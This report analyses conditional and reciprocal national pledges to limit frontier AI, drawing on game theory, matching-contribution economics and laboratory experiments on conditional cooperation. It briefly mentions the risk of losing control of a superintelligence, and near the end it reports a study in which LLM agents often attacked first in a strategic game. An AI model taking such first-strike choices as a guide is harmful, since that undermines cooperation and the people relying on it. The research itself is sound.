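# Conditional and reciprocal national commitments on AI

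## What a conditional national commitment is

A conditional national commitment is a pledge by a state whose content depends on a stated event, usually an action by other states. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) points out that governments have long traded such pledges in tariff talks. They are also common in climate diplomacy. In 2010, for example, the European Union offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries also acted. In artificial intelligence, a country would promise to hold back its most capable systems further than it otherwise would, provided that its rivals hold back theirs.

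An invented pledge shows the parts. Suppose that country A publishes this about its rival, country B:

> From January 2028, A will require an outside safety review of every AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If by 30 June 2028 B caps every training run at 10^27 operations and admits inspectors to its largest data centres, A will adopt the same cap. A panel of two inspectors from each country, with a chair from a third, will decide whether B has done so. A may drop the cap on 90 days' notice if the panel finds that B has broken its own. The cap ends in any case on 31 December 2030.

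| Part | In the invented pledge |
|---|---|
| Base pledge (what A does whatever others do) | The outside safety review |
| Conditional increment (the extra effort A promises if its condition is met) | The cap on training runs |
| Trigger (the event that switches the increment on) | B's cap, with inspectors in its largest data centres |
| Judge | The five-member panel |
| Deadline | 30 June 2028 |
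| Release | 90 days' notice after a breach, or the end of 2030 |

The cap applies to training computation, the arithmetic that chips perform while a developer builds a model. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review by Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), reports that most proposals for international limits rely on this measure, partly because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain.

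Small changes in the wording would change the pledge a great deal. If A deleted the safety review, it would have promised nothing until B moved. If it deleted the panel, A would decide for itself whether B had met the condition, and a government that no longer wanted the deal could always say B's cap was inadequate. The panel needs access to B's data centres. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends a modest first step, in which the United States and China tell each other where their major data centres are and what their systems can do, as groundwork for mutual verification. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) explains that most proposals plan for an end date because broad restrictions prevent benefits of AI as well as risks.

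### Five kinds of condition

Under a matching condition, A does more if its rivals do more. The condition can be all-or-nothing, as in the invented pledge, or graded, with a matching rate that sets how much extra effort A must make for each extra unit of effort B makes.

Under a participation condition, a state's promise takes effect once enough states have made the same one. Treaties often contain such a condition, called an entry-into-force threshold. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) gives a domestic example, the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. US states in the compact promise their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the national popular vote, if enough other states promise the same. No state has to act alone, and once enough have joined, their separate promises work like a single joint one.

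A support condition depends on outside help, typically money or technology from richer countries. A danger condition depends on the risks of the technology itself. For instance, Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" under which developers above a computation threshold would submit to audits, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause projects with unacceptable risks. Under a lead condition, a state promises to slow down only while it is ahead.

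The rest of this report focuses mainly on matching and participation conditions, because they tie one state's restraint to its rivals' restraint and so bear directly on the fear of falling behind. The other conditions are useful for comparison. Support conditions are the most common kind in climate pledges, which provide much of the real-world experience with conditional commitments. Danger conditions show how hard it is to define a trigger that everyone can observe. Matching conditions allow two rivals to slow down together, but under lead conditions, where each promises to slow down only while it is ahead, at most one would be slowing down at any time.

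### The Paris model

Proposals for AI pledges borrow their structure from the *Paris Agreement*, the 2015 treaty under the United Nations climate convention (UNFCCC). Each country sets its own targets in a "nationally determined contribution", which goes into a public registry. Every five years it submits a new one, which is supposed to go beyond the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition". Countries must pursue domestic measures towards their targets, but according to a United Nations legal note, they are not obliged to achieve them.

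Many contributions have two tiers. Indonesia promised to bring its 2030 emissions 29 per cent below business as usual on its own, and up to 41 per cent below with support. *Conditions (and risks) attached* (Pickering and colleagues, Devpolicy, 2019) counted 136 countries whose contributions depended at least partly on such support, and found that developing countries often left the conditions unclear. The Paris Agreement's 2018 rulebook did not address conditionality. *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC, 2024) estimates that world emissions in 2030 would be 5.9 per cent below their 2019 level if countries carried out their plans in full, and 0.8 per cent above it if they carried out only the unconditional parts.

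The Paris system mostly lacks a matching condition. In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) attribute free-riding by major polluters to the shortage of concrete conditions, and propose binding commitments that depend on one another. An AI agreement modeled on Paris would need the same change, because the United States and China are not waiting for funding from each other.

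### Two games

Whether a promise to match can help depends on what each side wants, as two simple models from game theory show. In both, two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. Each state ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), and A's ranking is listed first.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does:

| | B restrains | B races |
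|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

An assurance game changes one preference. Each side would now rather hold back together than race alone:

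| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) uses this ranking to describe Rousseau's "stag hunt", in which hunters catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. A country now does best to show restraint if others do, but it still does best to race if they race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last, and which one occurs depends on what countries expect each other to do.

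A matching promise works differently in each game. In an assurance game, A has no reason to break the promise and only needs to convince B that it will keep it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the promise leaves B to choose between restraint on both sides, worth 3, and racing on both sides, worth 2. This is why Dafoe and colleagues hold that a conditional commitment can overcome the dilemma while an unconditional one cannot. But once B has held back, A would gain by racing, so the promise works only if something binds A to it.

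### The security dilemma

Two states may fail to reach mutual restraint even when both would prefer it. Jervis defined the security dilemma as the problem that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping lanes, but that navy threatened every country with a coast or colonies. Similarly, an AI plan announced in one country can become an argument for racing in another, whatever the motives behind it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The institute cited a roadmap to superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment, announced by the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba.

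The strongest driver of the dilemma, in Jervis's account, is a state's fear of holding back while its rival does not. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) illustrates the assurance game with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone. With those payoffs, a state does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine. If the payoff for restraint alone is minus 50 instead, to represent something close to conquest, the game is still an assurance game, but the state needs to be about 86 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, and few governments are that sure.

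A matching condition reduces A's exposure to that worst outcome. Under the invented pledge, A adopts its cap only after the panel has confirmed B's, so A is exposed only for as long as B could cheat before the inspectors noticed, plus the 90 days' notice.

### Which game the United States and China think they are in

Economists and philosophers have modelled the AI race both ways. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country's security equals its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country becomes less secure if it slows down for safety while its rival races on. This conclusion follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for an accident that would ruin both countries. The paper justifies this weighting on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control over AI lies in the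 future.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence makes sense only if it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that if it would, war, loss of control and a seizure of power at home also become more likely. Because both countries share these dangers, both should prefer that nobody build it, which makes the race an assurance game (they call it a trust dilemma).

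Their example shows how much the decision to build depends on beliefs. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If Washington considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. If a credible Chinese pledge lowered the 20 per cent to below 10, the same reasoning would favour restraint.

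Roussel and colleagues fit both views into one model, in which racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and the result depends mainly on how much harm each government thinks a catastrophe would do. If they expect little enough harm, both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of this. If they expect more, they are in an assurance game. If they expect still more, each pauses in its own interest, without needing a promise from anyone.

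The model also has a lopsided case in which the leader would rather pause even if the other side races, and the laggard races to catch up. A matching promise does little there, because the leader would hurt itself by carrying out its threat to resume racing. A race is more likely when the two countries are nearly equal. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, but they concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

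Two-by-two games leave out a great deal, and *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that both of these games are usually inadequate models of the problem. But they describe how governments may see their choices, and that view can determine policy. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared Britain building alone, Russia building alone, and both building, and favoured building without considering that neither might build.

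In September 2026, both governments talked publicly as if they were in a race. Forlini (2026), in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, quotes President Trump saying "Whoever wins AI, wins!" and a Chinese spokesman dismissing the American debate as "fear-mongering". But public remarks are weak evidence of private beliefs, and Forlini also cites an adviser who said President Xi wanted a serious dialogue on the safety of the most advanced models.

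### Where things stood in December 2026

American companies had the most capable models, and Chinese developers were some months behind. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown coordinated with China, which some in China saw as an attempt to protect the American lead. After the 2026 summits between the American and Chinese presidents, the two countries still had no binding agreement to limit AI.

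Supporters of conditional pledges expect them to make governments less fearful, while critics expect the opposite. Supporters argue that a government can accept limits it would never risk alone if it knows that its rival will match them and that it can withdraw if the rival cheats. If supporters are right, states should meet each other's conditions and together do more than their base pledges require.

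Critics expect conditional commitments to lock in the lowest ambition. In their view, each side keeps its base pledge small to have something to bargain with, waits for the other to go first, and ends up doing no more than the less willing side would have done anyway. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the start of this pattern in AI diplomacy, where every major player endorses "responsible AI" while concrete limits are put off or watered down. If the critics are right, base pledges should stay close to what governments already planned, and the conditional increments should go unused.

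## How a promise to match changes each side's incentives

Economists study matching promises as a way of paying for public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who contributed nothing. AI restraint is a public good if it makes accidents less likely, because a country that races ahead also benefits from its rival's restraint.

### The arithmetic of a match

Suppose two states, A and B, can each supply a unit of restraint, such as an extra month of testing before a release. The state that supplies it loses 1, and each state gains 0.7. Their combined gain of 1.4 exceeds the loss, but a state that acts alone ends up 0.3 worse off. Each would therefore rather leave restraint to the other, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

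Now A promises to supply m units for every unit that B supplies. B still pays 1, but its decision produces 1 + m units in all, so its return is

0.7(1 + m) − 1

This is positive once m exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. With the promise, the restraint B must contribute for each unit of combined restraint falls from 1 unit to 1/(1 + m), and B contributes when that amount is below 0.7.

To match each unit B supplies, A gives up m and gets 0.7(1 + m), a net gain of 0.7 − 0.3m, which is positive as long as m is below 7/3, or about 2.33. Any rate between 0.43 and 2.33 therefore leaves both states better off than no restraint at all. But A gains less and B gains more as the rate rises, so two governments that both favor matching could still disagree about the rate. At a rate of 0.5, A gains 0.55 per unit B supplies and B gains only 0.05. At a rate of 1, each gains 0.4. At a rate of 2, A gains 0.1 and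 B gains 1.1.

### When both sides offer to match

In Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, the economist Joel Guttman let every participant make such an offer. His model has two stages. First, all participants announce the rates at which they will match one another. Then each chooses how much to contribute directly, knowing the rates, and the matching contributions follow. For identical participants with perfect information, he predicted an efficient result without any coercion. (An outcome is efficient, or Pareto optimal, if nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse.)

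A selfish state may offer to match another's restraint because matching can let it add to the total while supplying less itself. *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2006) compares matching with direct contributions for two countries, here called A and B, with matching rates m and n. If A restrains itself directly, B matches it, so A supplies only 1/(1 + n) of each unit added to the total. If A instead adds to the total by matching B's restraint, it supplies m/(1 + m) of each unit. When both rates are 0.5, A supplies 0.67 of each unit by the direct route and 0.33 by matching, so it would rather raise its matching rate and get B to do more. B has the same incentive.

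The incentive to raise rates disappears when m × n = 1, for instance when both rates are 1, or when one is 2 and the other is one half. The two countries' prices, 1/(1 + m) and 1/(1 + n), then add up to 1, the full cost of a unit. Each country keeps adding units until its benefit from the last one equals its price, so their combined benefit from that unit equals its full cost, which is the condition for efficiency.

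In the 0.7 example every unit is worth the same, so a state wants either as much restraint as possible or none. Boadway and colleagues use a model in which extra units are worth less and less. Suppose each country has 12 units of resources to divide between restraint and its own uses, and scores an outcome by multiplying total restraint by the resources it has left. Their formulas then give these results:

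| Arrangement | A's restraint | B's restraint | Total | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 4 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| A commits in advance to a fixed amount | 0 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 36 |
| Only A offers to match (at a rate of 0.5) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 81 | 54 |
| Both offer to match (at a rate of 1) | 6 | 6 | 12 | 72 | 72 |
| A makes an all-or-nothing offer; if B refuses, both act as if there were no promises | 5.3 | 6.7 | 12 | 80 | 64 |
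| The same, but if B refuses, A does nothing | 3 | 9 | 12 | 108 | 36 |

If A can commit only to a fixed amount, it does best to commit nothing, because every unit it promises lets B do less. This gives some theoretical support to the critics' worry about small base pledges. Mutual matching raises the total by half, to the efficient level of 12.

When only A can commit to matching, total restraint rises a little, but B ends up worse off than with no promises at all, because A stops supplying restraint directly and only matches what B does. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) describes the same effect, in which matching benefits the donor and harms the recipient, and shows how a commitment device can avoid it. A government may therefore have good reason to distrust a one-sided offer to match.

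An all-or-nothing offer, in which A promises a fixed amount if B reaches a stated level, is also efficient. How the two countries share the benefit depends on what happens if B refuses. If A can credibly threaten to do nothing, it can push B's score down to 36.

The results extend to countries with different costs of cutting pollution and different losses from it. In *The Efficiency of Voluntary Pollution Abatement when Countries can Commit* (Boadway, Song and Tremblay, 2009), such countries match one another's cuts, and total pollution still reaches an efficient level. A country that cares more about pollution takes on a larger share of the cuts. For example, if country A matches at a rate of 2 and country B at a rate of one half, A makes two thirds of the total cut. With more than two countries, the two rates in each pair still multiply to 1. If the countries can also trade emissions quotas,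 the cuts take place where they cost least.

### What the result assumes

These models assume that promises bind. In the first example, with a matching rate of 1, A gets 0.4 from each unit B supplies if it keeps its promise and 0.7 if it breaks it. If B expects A to break it, B will do nothing. *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (Guttman, 1982) answers that the parties will meet again, and nobody believes a state that has reneged. A gets 0.4 in every round if it keeps its promise, but 0.7 once and nothing afterwards if it breaks it. A therefore does better by keeping its promise if it values each round at more than 3/7 of the one before. That argument is weaker if A thinks the next round could settle the race, because A would then no longer need B's trust.

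Boadway and colleagues assume that countries can commit, but they describe other economists' proposals for making commitment possible. Countries would pay a deposit to a neutral institution, which would refund it if they kept their promises. In the example, a deposit of more than 0.3 per matched unit would be enough to make A do so. Conditional promises are typically harder to make binding than unconditional ones, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, probably because a state has to commit to a more complicated pattern of behaviour.

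The models also assume that each side can see what the other does. If B can fake a unit of restraint, it gains 0.7 from A's match, compared with 0.4 if it supplies a real one. A can also cheat by promising to match one for one and delivering less. B then gains from supplying a real unit only if A delivers at least 43 per cent of the promised match.

Finally, the two sides need comparable units. Suppose A matches a month of testing with something worth only 0.3 to B. B's return is then 0.7 + 0.3m − 1, so B breaks even only when the matching rate m reaches 1. Heitzig and colleagues argue that climate pledges contain few conditions, and that most of these are too vague or too hard to compare to make a difference.

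A narrow definition of the unit causes a different problem. Boadway and colleagues (2006) add a second public good that no promise covers and that the countries contribute to after the first. If both countries contribute to it, the promise to match on the first has no effect, because the countries offset it by adjusting their later contributions to the second. In AI, two states might match each other's limits on training and then undo the bargain by changing what they spend on safety research.

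### Offers in the form of schedules

Guttman limited each participant to a single matching rate, partly because more complicated offers would have made the model unmanageable. A conditional contribution mechanism instead lets each participant submit a schedule of the form "I give x if the others give y", without needing to know what the others want. The mechanism then carries out the highest set of contributions that meets everyone's conditions.

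*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) sets out the simplest version. Each participant either contributes or does not, and names the smallest number of contributors, itself included, at which it will contribute. *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) gives an example with five participants, in which each contribution costs the contributor 1 and is worth 0.4 to every participant. If only two contribute, each of them loses 0.2, but if three do, each of them gains 0.2. If three participants say "at least three" and the other two refuse, the three contribute. None of the three can gain by dropping out, because the remaining two contributors would then stop as well.

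States could also offer different amounts of effort. Suppose A and B submit these schedules, in units that again cost 1 and are worth 0.7 to each:

| If B does at least | A will do | If A does at least | B will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The mechanism solves the schedules by starting at the highest offers and working down. If A did 10, B would do 8, but A requires 9 from B to do 10 and offers only 6 in return for 8. B does 6 in return for 6, and so does A, so both settle at 6 and each gains 0.7 × 12 − 6 = 2.4. A doing 3 and B doing 4 would also satisfy both schedules, as would both doing nothing, but the mechanism takes the highest outcome. B never offers 9, so A's top offer goes unused. The less willing state therefore limits the result, though both do far more than they would alone.

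Jobst Heitzig generalised the idea in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025). A country's "conditional commitment function" gives the most it will do for each combination of efforts by the others, and that amount may never fall when the others do more. This rule guarantees a single highest outcome. Each country could write its function into domestic law, so no international authority would have to enforce the bargain.

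Heitzig shows how such commitments could have produced the package deal of the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn. The United States would reduce its oil imports if France cut tariffs, France would cut tariffs if Germany stimulated its economy, and Germany would do so if Britain cut tariffs. Britain's condition was action by Japan, Japan's was faster growth in Canada, and Canada's commitment depended on the United States. If any country had withdrawn, every concession would have lapsed except two that the United States and Japan made unconditionally. The example also suggests a way around the problem of finding comparable units, because each government judged for itself whether the concession it wanted was worth what it had to do in return.

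### Why nobody may act

If B submits a schedule of zeros, no conditional offer from A will take effect. Only an unconditional offer would change anything, and A would lose 0.3 per unit by making one. A therefore does no worse by submitting zeros itself, and then B has no reason to change its schedule either. Heitzig proves that any outcome can be an equilibrium if every participant likes it at least as much as doing nothing extra, and "nothing extra" meets that test. The all-zeros outcome is no longer stable if the participants can revise their schedules together, which is one argument for negotiating an exchange of offers instead of waiting for them.

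Matching rates can lead to the same dead end. In a footnote, Boadway and colleagues describe a case in which the two rates multiply to more than 1, and each country keeps raising its rate while cutting its direct effort. Both end up with high matching rates and no direct effort to match. The paper sets the case aside as implausible because both countries would have to expect unstable outcomes.

A base pledge can start the matching. Suppose A and B have the schedules in the table but no mechanism to find the highest outcome, so each only reacts to what the other is already doing. If both start at zero, neither moves. If A has a base pledge of 3, B responds with 4, and they settle there. If A's base pledge is 6, B responds with 6. A base pledge of 2 has no effect, because B's first step requires 3 from A. The base pledge also carries a risk, since A loses 0.9 on a pledge of 3 if B's schedule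 turns out to be all zeros. And if both states can still choose their schedules, they can both stop at their base pledges.

The mechanism in *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler 2026) relies on repetition and a default rule. In each round, every participant makes two offers. The mechanism then rewrites all the offers to match the outcome just reached, and the rewritten offers stand unless somebody changes them. Suppose A and B have reached 3 and 4. A's default offer is now "3 if B does 4", and B's is "4 if A does 3". A can keep that offer and add a second, "6 if B does 6". If B adds the corresponding offer, they can move up to 6 each, and if B does not, they stay at 3 and 4. With only one offer each, A would have to give up the existing deal to propose a better one, which is why Reischmann found that participants limited to single offers can get stuck.

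Under the default rule, "nobody acts" is still an equilibrium in a single round, as Oechssler acknowledges. But over many rounds, participants have little to lose by trying conditional offers, and once two offers are compatible, a state that cuts back causes the whole deal to collapse. Oechssler proves that only efficient outcomes last under these conditions. His proof assumes that participants look back only one round and expect the others not to change the rewritten offers, and he describes the paper as very preliminary. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* reports laboratory tests of an earlier version of the mechanism, in which almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient when participants had complete information.

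### When a lead is worth having

So far the states have cared only about cost and shared safety. In an AI race, a state that holds back more than its rival also falls behind. Suppose that each unit of difference is worth L to the state that gets ahead and costs the other state the same. If A matches at rate m, B's return on a unit of restraint becomes

0.7(1 + m) − 1 − L(1 − m)

At a matching rate of 1, the last term disappears. B gains 0.4 however much it values a lead, because neither side gets ahead. At any other rate the lead matters, and it matters more as L grows:

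| Value of a lead (L) | Matching rates that benefit both | A's gain from breaking a one-for-one promise, per unit | Share of its match A can hide before B loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 to 2.33 | 0.3 | 57% |
| 1 | 0.76 to 1.31 | 1.3 | 24% |
| 5 | 0.93 to 1.08 | 5.3 | 7% |

A loose bargain with patchy inspection can work when a lead is worth little. When a lead is worth several times as much as the restraint itself, the two states need almost exact parity, so a small disagreement about units can make the deal fail. The deposit needed to keep A honest rises from 0.3 to 5.3 per unit, and B needs to be sure of catching all but the smallest violations. That standard is hard to meet for AI. Under a cap on training computation, for example, a developer could keep racing by getting more capability out of each operation, and inspectors who counted chips would not detect this.

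One-for-one matching also preserves the existing gap. The leader may like that, but a laggard that expects to catch up gives up that prospect, which fits the Chinese suspicion that a slowdown would protect the American lead. A higher matching rate for the leader might compensate the laggard, but the range of acceptable rates is narrow when L is large.

Conditional offers stop helping when a situation falls outside Oechssler's definition of a dilemma game. The definition covers prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and contests for a prize, and it has two requirements. Each side must benefit, or at least not suffer, when the other does more, and some outcome must be better for both than the one they are stuck in. An AI race fails the second requirement if one government expects to win and prefers winning to any restraint its rival would accept. No matching rate or schedule can then satisfy both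 sides unless that government changes its mind about its chances of winning or about the danger.

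## Laboratory experiments on conditional cooperation

In laboratory experiments, many people match what others give even when they gain nothing by it, whereas theories of matching mostly assume that each side cares only about its own payoff. But most of these people give slightly less than they see others give, and over repeated rounds that shortfall is enough to make cooperation decline.

### The public goods game

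In the standard public goods game, four people each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a joint project. Each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so it returns 1.6 to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, and if nobody gives anything, each keeps 20. If one person gives nothing while the other three give everything, that person ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each.

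If a participant gives 10 tokens, an observer cannot tell whether she would have given 10 in any case or was responding to what she expected the others to give. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, avoided this problem with the "strategy method", in which participants state a complete plan. Each of 44 students in Zurich first chose a single amount to give, then filled in a table with what they would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll picked one person in each group of four whose table would count, and the other three gave the single amounts they had chosen. If those amounts averaged 6 tokens, and the fourth person had entered 5 for an average of 6, that person gave 5.

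Any table could count, so careless answers could cost the students money. They played only once and anonymously, so nobody could profit from a reputation for generosity, and a purely selfish student would have entered 21 zeros.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, repeated the exercise with 140 students and found a similar mix:

| Type of plan | Fischbacher and colleagues (44 students) | Fischbacher and Gächter (140 students) |
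|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more | 50% | 55% |
| Free riders, who give nothing whatever others do | 30% | 23% |
| People who match up to a point and then give less | 14% | 12% |
| Other | 7% | 10% |

Thöni and Volk (2018) found the same pattern in *Conditional cooperation*, which pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations. The studies had sometimes classified participants differently, but when the same classification was applied to all of them, conditional cooperators were still the most common type and free riders were still frequent.

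However, few conditional cooperators fully match what others give. In the 2001 experiment, only four of the 22 did so at every level, and across all 22 tables only 12 per cent of the entries were higher than what the others gave.

### Why giving declines

When people play the game repeatedly, they usually give less as the rounds go by. James Andreoni found in 1988 that giving recovered when he restarted the game, which should not happen if people had given less simply because they learned that free riding pays.

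Fischbacher and Gächter found a better explanation by having the same students fill in the tables and play ten ordinary rounds, in groups that changed every round. Before seeing each round's result, the students also estimated what the others would contribute. The average contribution started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 tokens a round, and it declined in all six sessions.

The researchers then simulated the rounds with artificial players. Players who gave as much as they expected others to give kept giving about 8 tokens, even when they formed their expectations the way the students did. Players who used the students' actual tables closely reproduced the decline. Giving also fell when every simulated player used the same average table, so the decline could start without free riders. In that table, a player gives 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 tokens for each token the others give on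 average.

A small example shows how quickly imperfect matching adds up. Suppose two states each begin with 10 units of restraint, and in every later round each responds to what the other did in the round before:

| Rule that both states follow | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match in full | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Do 90% of what the other did | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 0 |
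| Do 90%, but never less than a base pledge of 5 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5 | 5 |
| Follow the average Zurich table | 10 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Under the 90 per cent rule, restraint falls below half its starting level by the eighth round, although neither state ever refuses to cooperate. A base pledge puts a floor under the decline. Generosity on one side can also slow it. If one state does 90 per cent of what it sees and the other does 110 per cent, restraint falls by only about 1 per cent every two rounds, but the generous state does more than its partner in every second round and never does less. (The Zurich students' gifts fell more slowly than the last row suggests, because they revised their expectations gradually and gave somewhat more than their tables predicted.)

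Two honest states could produce the same decline by accident. If each fully matches the restraint it can confirm, but its inspectors can confirm only 90 per cent of the other's restraint, each in effect matches only 90 per cent, and restraint declines as before. The Zurich students did not have this problem because they learned the exact total after every round.

### Tests of matching and conditional offers

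Joel Guttman also tested his idea of mutual matching in the laboratory. His paper *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence* reports that participants gave more when others did, and that combined giving fell at first but later recovered. These results count against the conventional theory, in which people take everyone else's gifts as fixed.

Reischmann (2015), in *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism*, tested binding conditional offers more directly, using the binary mechanism of Reischmann and Oechssler. The 195 participants, mainly students, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of five. In each round, participants either kept 10 points or gave them all to a project, which paid every member 6 points for each contributor. A lone contributor therefore lost 4 points, but if all five contributed, each got 30 points instead of 10.

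In the control groups, participants chose whether to contribute. In the other groups, each participant told a computer how many others had to contribute before they would, and the computer applied the mechanism. Some groups knew that all five members benefited from the project. In the rest, each member had a 20 per cent chance of getting nothing from it, and nobody knew who else was in that position.

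| Share contributing in the last ten rounds, among those who benefited | Conditional offers | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone known to benefit | 93% (8 groups) | 60% (7 groups) |
| Benefits of others unknown | 81% (12 groups) | 53% (12 groups) |

The two methods performed about equally well in the early rounds. Giving then declined in the control groups, as it usually does, but not in the groups with conditional offers. When everyone knew that all five benefited, at least four people contributed in each of these groups in the last four rounds.

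When participants did not know who benefited, giving under conditional offers collapsed near the end, more sharply than in the control groups. Some people tried to free-ride on an arrangement that depended on their contributions, and everyone else's contributions stopped too. Reischmann attributes part of the collapse to mistakes and part to groups that had not yet settled on a stable arrangement. Two governments negotiating over AI would be closer to this case, since neither knows how much the other values restraint. The threat of collapse discourages cheating, but a collapse caused by one government's misjudgement would hurt both.

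Offers of varying size were somewhat less successful than yes-or-no offers. With complete information, almost 80 per cent of outcomes were efficient in *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods*, compared with 92 per cent in Reischmann's yes-or-no version.

Conditional offers succeed even though most people prefer to give a little less than others do. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) point out a difference that explains this. The strategy method applies one person's table to gifts that the others have already fixed, and never plays the tables against one another. If it did, contributions would be low. Two people who each promised 90 per cent of the other's effort could both keep their promises only by doing nothing, and if everyone used the average Zurich table, they would settle at 1.7 tokens out of 20.

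A yes-or-no offer removes the option of contributing slightly less, so anyone who wants the others to contribute has to contribute in full or risk losing the whole deal. Gudmundsson and Hougaard show that a graded promise can also work if each participant matches the others' average, rounded down to a whole unit. Once everyone gives the same whole number, the rounding no longer lowers contributions. For AI, this favours a condition that sets a specific level, such as a cap of 10^27 operations, over a promise of "comparable" effort, which each side could interpret slightly in its own favour.

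### How far the results apply to states

The students in the two Zurich experiments earned about $21 and $30 on average. Higher stakes could make people cooperate more or less. *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022) tested people online in eight versions of a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first. Few second movers matched the first mover's cooperation in all eight. Second movers matched it more often when they had less to gain from defecting and when defecting would hurt the other player more. An AI race raises both the gain from defecting and the harm to the other player, but a government that regards its rival as an enemy may give little weight to the rival's losses.

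In some respects states are better placed to cooperate than the students. They can talk to each other, build reputations and punish a partner in other areas of policy. Fischbacher and Gächter list communication and punishment among the ways to sustain cooperation. Two rivals can also respond to each other more forcefully than a group can. When four people each match the average of the others, someone who withdraws 3 tokens lowers each of the others' contributions by only 1. When two states match each other in full, one that withdraws 3 units lowers the other's contribution by 3.

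The biggest difference between these games and an AI race is that no player could win by moving first. A student who kept 20 tokens in one round had no advantage in the next, and the others could respond by giving less. In an AI race, progress accumulates, and a government may fear that a rival's first successful breach would leave it no chance to respond.

### Experiments with AI agents

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, included such a danger in a game between AI models. In each round, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing. The outcomes were ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the first attack ended the game, so the victim could not retaliate later. Four models each played 20 games under every set of rules:

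| Rules | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| The same, with non-binding public messages | 42.5% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |

In the first two versions, nearly all the attacks came in the opening round. Messages helped, but in many games one side still attacked while the other held back.

A known end date undermines voluntary restraint because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it either. This could be a problem for AI agreements that expire on a fixed date. Reischmann's participants also knew when their game would end, but under conditional offers they kept contributing through the last round if they knew that everyone benefited. A binding match seems to protect against this because a participant who withdraws in the last round loses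 the others' contributions in that same round.

AI agents are poor substitutes for people, let alone governments. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared them with human participants in a large prisoner's dilemma experiment. The agents reproduced the overall course of cooperation, but they varied less than people and followed different rules for responding to others. Chupilkin also warns against applying his results directly to states. The experiments are more useful for checking whether a mechanism works among self-interested players.

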